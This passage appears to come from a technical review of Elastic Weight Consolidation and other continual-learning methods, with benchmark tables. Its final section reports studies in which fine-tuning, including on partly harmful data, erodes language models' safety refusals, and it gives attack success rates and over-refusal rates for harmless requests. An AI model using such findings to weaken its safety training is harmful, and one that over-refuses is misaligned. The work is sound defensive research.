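MAS fell 18 points behind EWC here, although it matched the other measures in Benzing's experiments and slightly beat them in those of Aljundi and colleagues. Its best λ lay inside the range, so the limit on λ doesn't explain the difference. Rankings of importance measures evidently don't carry over from one setting to another.

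When a model with 3 billion weights learned three language tasks in sequence, the normalised penalty scored 0.11 points below EWC with the empirical Fisher. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.48 to 1.27 points, so the test shows no gain.

Logit reversal appears only in Wiest's broader study, which chose each method's settings on the same scores it reports, so its figures are optimistic for every method. EWC again uses the empirical Fisher. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions of an image. All figures are percentages.

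| Benchmark | No penalty | EWC | Logit reversal | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 29.0 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 63.3 |
| Language tasks, score | 57.6 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Image segmentation, overlap | 9.2 | 9.5 | 30.8 | 46.8 |

With λ tuned for each method, logit reversal did worse than EWC on ImageNet-R and no better on language. This suggests that part of its large advantage in Liu and Chang's experiments came from the scale of the importances. On segmentation, both remedies helped a lot, while EWC was not much better than no penalty at any λ in the search. On forecasting and image generation, the normalised penalty was slightly worse than EWC.

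In a further test on CIFAR-100, label noise widened the gaps between the methods. With clean labels, accuracy was 56.2% for EWC, 59.3% for logit reversal and 59.8% for the normalised penalty. After Wiest flipped a quarter of the training labels, accuracy fell to 27.7%, 46.0% and 53.2%, respectively.

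## How well the penalties prevent forgetting

EWC classified about 99% of test images correctly on Split MNIST in van de Ven's 2025 comparison of Fisher estimators, where the network only had to choose between two given digits. In a 2026 benchmark on the same digits, where the network apparently had to choose among all ten, EWC got 18.9%, about the same as a network trained with no penalty.

### Three test settings

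Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias distinguished three settings for continual learning in 2018. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate them with Split MNIST, where the network learns the ten digits two at a time.

| Setting | Does the network know the task? | Question about an image of a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Yes | Is it a 2 or a 3? |
| Domain-incremental | No | Is it even or odd? |
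| Class-incremental | No | Which of the ten digits is it? |

The task-incremental setting allows a separate output layer for each task, or even a separate network for each task, which would forget nothing. A continual learner therefore has to beat separate networks on accuracy or storage. While training, EWC stores three numbers per weight, as many as three separate networks would, so it saves memory only from the fourth task on.

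Van de Ven and colleagues find that weight penalties work in the task-incremental and domain-incremental settings but often struggle in the class-incremental one. Results in the domain-incremental setting are uneven, though. In Kao and colleagues' tests, EWC did far worse when all tasks shared one set of outputs.

### Why the boundary between old and new classes goes missing

While a network learns the digits 2 and 3, it trains only on images of those digits. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to an absent class's logit equals the probability the network gives that class, which is always positive. Each training step therefore pushes down the logits for 0 and 1, and there are no images of those digits to push them back up. Joint training and replay include such images. EWC has only its penalty on moving the weights, which barely restrains the logits for the new digits.

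If the softmax left out the outputs for 2 and 3 during the first task, the old loss does not depend on them, so their importance is exactly zero. Even a perfect copy of the old loss would not stop them from rising. If the softmax included them, the network learned to give them almost no probability, so their importance is close to zero.

A model with one free weight shows the effect in the second case. Suppose that after training on the old task, the network gives every image a probability of 0.999 for an old class and 0.001 for a new one. The free weight is the new class's bias, which is added to that class's logit for every input. The Fisher information of this bias is about 0.001. Training on images of the new class with $\lambda=1$ raises the bias by 11.4. The probability of the right answer is then 0.989 for new images and 0.011 for old ones. The penalty is 0.065, while the loss on the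 old task has risen by 4.5.

Joint training on equal numbers of old and new images would raise the bias by 6.9 and give each image a probability of 0.5, the best possible with one bias. EWC reaches the same point with a λ of about 72, but the λ it needs depends on the old model's confidence. If the old probability had been 0.9999, λ would have to be about 540, and that larger λ would also hold every other weight in the network closer to its old value. Logit reversal addresses this weakness by giving confident examples a large importance.

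In the task-incremental setting, a higher output for the new class does no harm, because the network classifies old images without using that output. The penalty then only has to preserve the features the tasks share and the differences among the old outputs, and the Fisher measures how sensitive these are to changes in the weights.

### Comparisons with replay and output matching

Van de Ven and colleagues note that a small amount of replay can be enough, because keeping a skill takes less training than learning it.

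Output matching penalises changes in the network's outputs on a chosen set of inputs. It computes these changes directly, whereas EWC's penalty approximates them by a quadratic in the weights. Output matching therefore avoids the errors that come from keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix and from moving far from the old weights. The inputs are hard to choose, however. A method called learning without forgetting (LwF) uses those of the new task, so it needs no old data. Van de Ven and colleagues say it tends to work well when the inputs of the tasks have a similar structure, but the new inputs may not test what the network learned on the old task.

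Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017) ran an early direct comparison of EWC with replay in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They used handwritten digits, photographs of 200 bird species and recordings of 100 kinds of sound. A pretrained network first turned the photographs and recordings into lists of features. The replay method, GeppNet, stores all its training data. The score is the accuracy on everything learned so far, divided by the accuracy of an ordinary network trained on all the data at once. The table gives the average score over the datasets.

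| Method | Shuffled inputs | One new class at a time | Two unrelated datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.594 | 0.085 | 0.600 |
| EWC | 0.586 | 0.087 | 0.913 |
| GeppNet (replay) | 0.284 | 0.818 | 0.275 |

In the middle column, the network first learned half the classes together and then the rest one by one. Learning a single class per session is the extreme case of a missing comparison, because the network can fit each session perfectly by always answering with the newest class. With EWC, the network did this on the digits, learning every new digit but keeping only about 0.1% of its accuracy on the first five. On the birds, it learned none of the new species and still forgot most of the old ones.

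EWC did best when the network learned birds and then sounds, or the reverse. It kept 94% of the reference accuracy on the birds and all of it on the sounds. Kemker and colleagues suggest that the features of the two datasets overlap little. If so, the network can learn the second task mostly by moving its weights in directions where the first task's loss is flat.

GeppNet's low scores in the other two columns are probably weak evidence about replay in general. Its hidden layer is a self-organising map, which arranges inputs on a two-dimensional grid. On shuffled inputs, GeppNet retained the first version but hardly learned the later ones. It was also slow, taking 1,123 minutes to learn the birds class by class, compared with 13 for EWC.

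The benchmark in *Context Channel Capacity* (Cheng, 2026) compares the methods on Split MNIST, with four runs each. Forgetting is the fall in a task's accuracy from its best value to its final one, averaged over all tasks but the last. Both columns are in per cent.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 18.7 | 97.1 |
| EWC | 18.9 | 97.6 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 16.4 | 97.1 |
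| LwF | 24.2 | 54.8 |
| Replay | 85.9 | 12.5 |

A network that always answers 8 or 9, the digits of the last task, gets about 20% right. The two weight penalties therefore preserved almost nothing. LwF forgot less, partly because it learned the earlier tasks less well. Its figures imply that its best accuracy on them averaged at most 85%. Replay came much closer to the roughly 98% accuracy that a simple network reaches when trained on all ten digits at once.

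To explain the failures, Cheng offers a theorem that a learner must forget as much as possible, whatever its algorithm, if it isn't told which task it faces. The benchmark results contradict this, since LwF wasn't told the task and forgot about half as much as plain training. A network trained on all ten digits together isn't told the task either and solves the problem, so one set of weights can serve all the tasks. With the penalties, the network doesn't train on old and new digits together, and that is what it lacks.

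### Changing which layers can learn

Even when the task is known, the ranking of methods depends on how much of the network can change. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, compared online EWC, Synaptic Intelligence, LwF and two other methods on a ResNet-18, which has eight blocks of layers. They trained either all eight blocks or only the last one, two, three or six, and repeated the comparison on five image datasets with eleven task orders each.

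For every pair of these regimes, they measured how closely the rankings of the five methods agreed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST (clothing images) to 0.79 on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Five methods form ten pairs, so on average two or three pairs are in a different order at a τ of 0.49, and about one is at 0.79. The rankings differed most between the regime that trained one block and the one that trained all of them.

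Two features of the experiment could exaggerate the effect. All regimes used the same settings, including $\lambda=5{,}000$ for online EWC, although the best $\lambda$ probably changes with the number of weights that can move, a limitation Iordache and colleagues acknowledge. Some methods also had nearly equal accuracy, so chance alone would sometimes reorder them, and Iordache and colleagues do not report how much the rankings vary between repeated runs of a single regime. The network also started from random weights, so its frozen layers computed random features, unlike those of a pretrained model.

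### Continued pretraining of a language model

EWC is harder to apply to pretrained models, because the old task is everything the model learned in pretraining and the data are usually unavailable. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained all the weights of the two-billion-weight version of Gemma2, a Google language model, to predict the next token in the first 10% of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web pages. To estimate importance, they computed the empirical Fisher on the questions and answers of MMLU, the broad test of knowledge mentioned earlier, in place of the pretraining data.

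They ran the training with λ set to 0, $10^2$, $10^3$, $10^6$, $10^9$ and $10^{12}$, and tested each model on seven benchmarks in English and in Lithuanian.

- Without the penalty, average accuracy dropped sharply, often below that of the original model. The model lost much of its ability to solve school mathematics problems, which the web text hardly contains.
- With intermediate values, the model kept its English accuracy on all seven benchmarks and improved in Lithuanian on five. It kept its mathematical ability when λ was above about $10^6$.
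- At $10^{12}$ the model hardly changed from the original.

They also measured fluency with perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. As λ grew, the model's perplexity on English text approached that of the original model. They used a larger Lithuanian model to score its Lithuanian answers, which became less natural from about $\lambda=10^9$. Useful values of λ therefore spanned several powers of ten.

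Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge that the Hessian offers no clear justification for using MMLU in place of the pretraining data. The original weights do not minimize the loss on MMLU, so the penalty does not describe that loss. The other reading of the empirical Fisher still applies: the penalty keeps the loss on each MMLU example near its old value. MMLU was also one of the seven benchmarks, but the results on the other six are independent evidence that the model kept its skills.

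The experiment doesn't compare the penalty with any other method, not even a uniform penalty on all weights, so it shows that holding the weights back helped but doesn't show whether the Fisher contributed. The unpenalised run often did worse than the original model even on the Lithuanian tests, so it may have done enough damage that any restraint would have helped. Storing the anchor and the importances for two billion weights also takes about 16 gigabytes.

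### One shared low-rank adapter

A low-rank adapter reduces the number of weights to train by freezing a weight matrix $W$ and learning a change to it as the product $AB$ of a tall, narrow matrix $A$ and a short, wide matrix $B$. Many continual-learning methods for pretrained models give each task its own adapter. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* describes EWC-LoRA, which uses one adapter for all tasks and an EWC penalty. It handles each new task in three steps.

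1. Set $A$ to zero and $B$ to random values, so that the product starts at zero.
2. Train $A$ and $B$ on the new task with the penalty $\frac\lambda2\sum_{ij}F_{ij}\,(AB)_{ij}^2$.
3. Add $AB$ to $W$, compute the empirical Fisher diagonal for the entries of $W$, and add it to 0.9 times the running total $F$.

The frozen matrix $W$ is the anchor, so the displacement from the anchor is the product $AB$ itself and no separate copy is necessary.

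The importances belong to the entries of $W$, even though $A$ and $B$ have far fewer entries, because the model depends on the two factors only through their product. If both factors are single numbers, this is the two-weight network again. Penalties built on separate Fishers for $A$ and $B$ would discourage raising one number and lowering the other, even if the product stays the same, and would be too small when both are raised. A penalty on the product avoids both errors.

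On Split CIFAR-100, the shared adapter's final accuracy was 83.0% without a penalty, 86.4% with separate penalties and 87.9% with the penalty on the product. A Fisher computed once, before the first task, gave only 83.9%. The researchers attribute this last result to irrelevant directions added by the frozen weights. But they also prove that the gradients with respect to $W$ and to the change in $W$ are identical, so the frozen weights cannot add anything to the diagonal. A more likely reason is that this Fisher was computed on a model that had not yet learned any of the tasks.

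They then compared the method with several that use a separate adapter for each task. All the tests were class-incremental and used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large set of labelled photographs. DomainNet mixes six visual styles, such as sketches and photographs, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that standard classifiers often misclassify. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

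| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter, no penalty | 83.0 | 69.8 | 64.9 | 40.0 |
| Shared adapter with EWC | 87.9 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
| InfLoRA (adapter per task) | 86.3 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 50.8 |
| SD-LoRA (adapter per task) | 86.8 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 55.2 |
| CL-LoRA (adapter per task) | 87.7 | 71.1 | 78.7 | 57.6 |
| All tasks together | 92.8 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 65.0 |

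EWC did best on three datasets, though its lead over CL-LoRA on CIFAR-100 is smaller than the spread between runs. It lost clearly on ImageNet-R, where the penalty helped the model retain old classes well but slowed its learning of new ones. The comparison doesn't include a replay method.

These scores are far above EWC's in class-incremental tests with networks trained from scratch. Pretraining probably explains much of the difference, because the pretrained model's features already separate many of the classes. Even with no penalty, the shared adapter scored 83.0% on CIFAR-100.

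The importances save memory over separate adapters only when there are many tasks. The vision transformer's typical weight matrix has 768 rows and 768 columns, so its importances take 589,824 numbers, while an adapter of rank 10 for that matrix takes 15,360. The importances therefore take as much memory as about 38 adapters, and the tests had at most 20 tasks. Training used about 24 gigabytes of memory with EWC, 18 without a penalty, 20 with InfLoRA and 37 with SD-LoRA. Training with EWC took about as long as training without a penalty.

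Computing the exact Fisher on 500 random images gave 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.9% for the empirical Fisher. The best λ was $10^5$ for the exact Fisher and $10^7$ for the empirical one. This agrees with van de Ven's finding that the choice of estimator changes the best λ much more than the accuracy. The decay factor also had little effect. Single runs with values from 0.3 to 1 ended between 87.5% and 88.2%, and a run that kept only the latest task's Fisher ended at 86.6%.

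The researchers also recomputed the Fisher of early tasks after training on later ones, which requires the old data. The overall size of the importances stayed close to the original, and the ranking of the weights changed only slightly. The cosine similarity between the old and new importances, which depends most on the largest ones, fell steadily. So the stored values become outdated as the weights move, but they still identify roughly the right weights.

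The method also worked on language models that learned four text-classification tasks in sequence. Over three task orders, a one-billion-weight LLaMA model averaged 63.1% with EWC and 60.0% with O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks at right angles to each other. T5-large, an older language model, averaged 76.4% with EWC and 75.0% with O-LoRA.

### Keeping a language model's safety training

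Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful. In continual-learning terms, refusing is the old task. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less attention to how well the classical methods preserve safety than to how well they preserve task performance.

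Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested EWC in this role. They trained LLaMA2-7B, which has seven billion weights, on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned an adapter on mathematics problems, film-review sentiment or programming. A second model judged how often the fine-tuned model complied with harmful requests, averaged over three test sets. In each cell, the first number is this attack success rate, where lower is better, and the second is the score on the new task, both in per cent.

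| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| Replay with stored outputs | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

Here LwF kept the model's last hidden layer close to its old values on the new inputs. The replay method stored 250 or 500 safety examples and the old model's logits for them.

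EWC reduced harmful answers in every column, but much less evenly than the other two. On mathematics the penalty was too weak to preserve the model's refusals, and on programming it was so strong that the model lost more than half of its new skill. Alssum and colleagues report one result per task rather than results for a range of λ, so another value may give a better balance on each task.

A harder test, in which some of the user's data were harmful, did not include EWC. With 10% harmful examples mixed into the mathematics data, the attack success rate was 76.7% for plain fine-tuning, 2.7% for LwF and 2.3% for replay. With 20%, it rose to 55.6% for LwF and 3.5% for replay. LwF does not use the old safety examples, so it depends on the new inputs, and more of these train the model to behave unsafely as the harmful share grows. But replay made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked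 harmful. With 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of them, compared with 3.0% for LwF.

A second test used longer sequences of tasks and models that already had their developers' safety training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned adapters for three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. Their own method trains only on examples with medium-sized gradients, because they found that examples with large gradients damage safety most. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

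| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random subset of the examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Matching the original model's outputs | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Examples with middling gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

EWC halved the rate on Qwen2.5 and did little for the other two models. Bach and colleagues write that it made LLaMA-3.1 less safe, but their figures show a small improvement, well within the variation between stages and runs. On HarmBench, a more varied set of attacks, EWC scored worse than plain fine-tuning, at 31.0% against 27.8%, but this difference is also within the noise. On LLaMA-3.1, training on a random subset of the examples preserved safety better than EWC on both sets of attacks. Task performance with EWC stayed within a point of plain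 fine-tuning for all three models, which could mean that the penalty was too weak.

Output matching worked well for Alssum and colleagues but hardly helped here. One group matched hidden layers and the other matched output probabilities, and they started from different safety training, so neither result settles how output matching compares with EWC for this purpose.

Two known weaknesses of the Fisher could explain why EWC protects safety unevenly. First, a well-trained model refuses harmful requests with near certainty, so the Fisher may assign low importance to the weights behind those refusals. Second, the Fisher approximates curvature only at the trained weights, which does not indicate how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe. Bach and colleagues draw on Peng and colleagues (2024), who found that a model stays safe within a region around its trained weights and becomes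 unsafe abruptly at the edge. EWC's quadratic penalty instead grows smoothly with distance.
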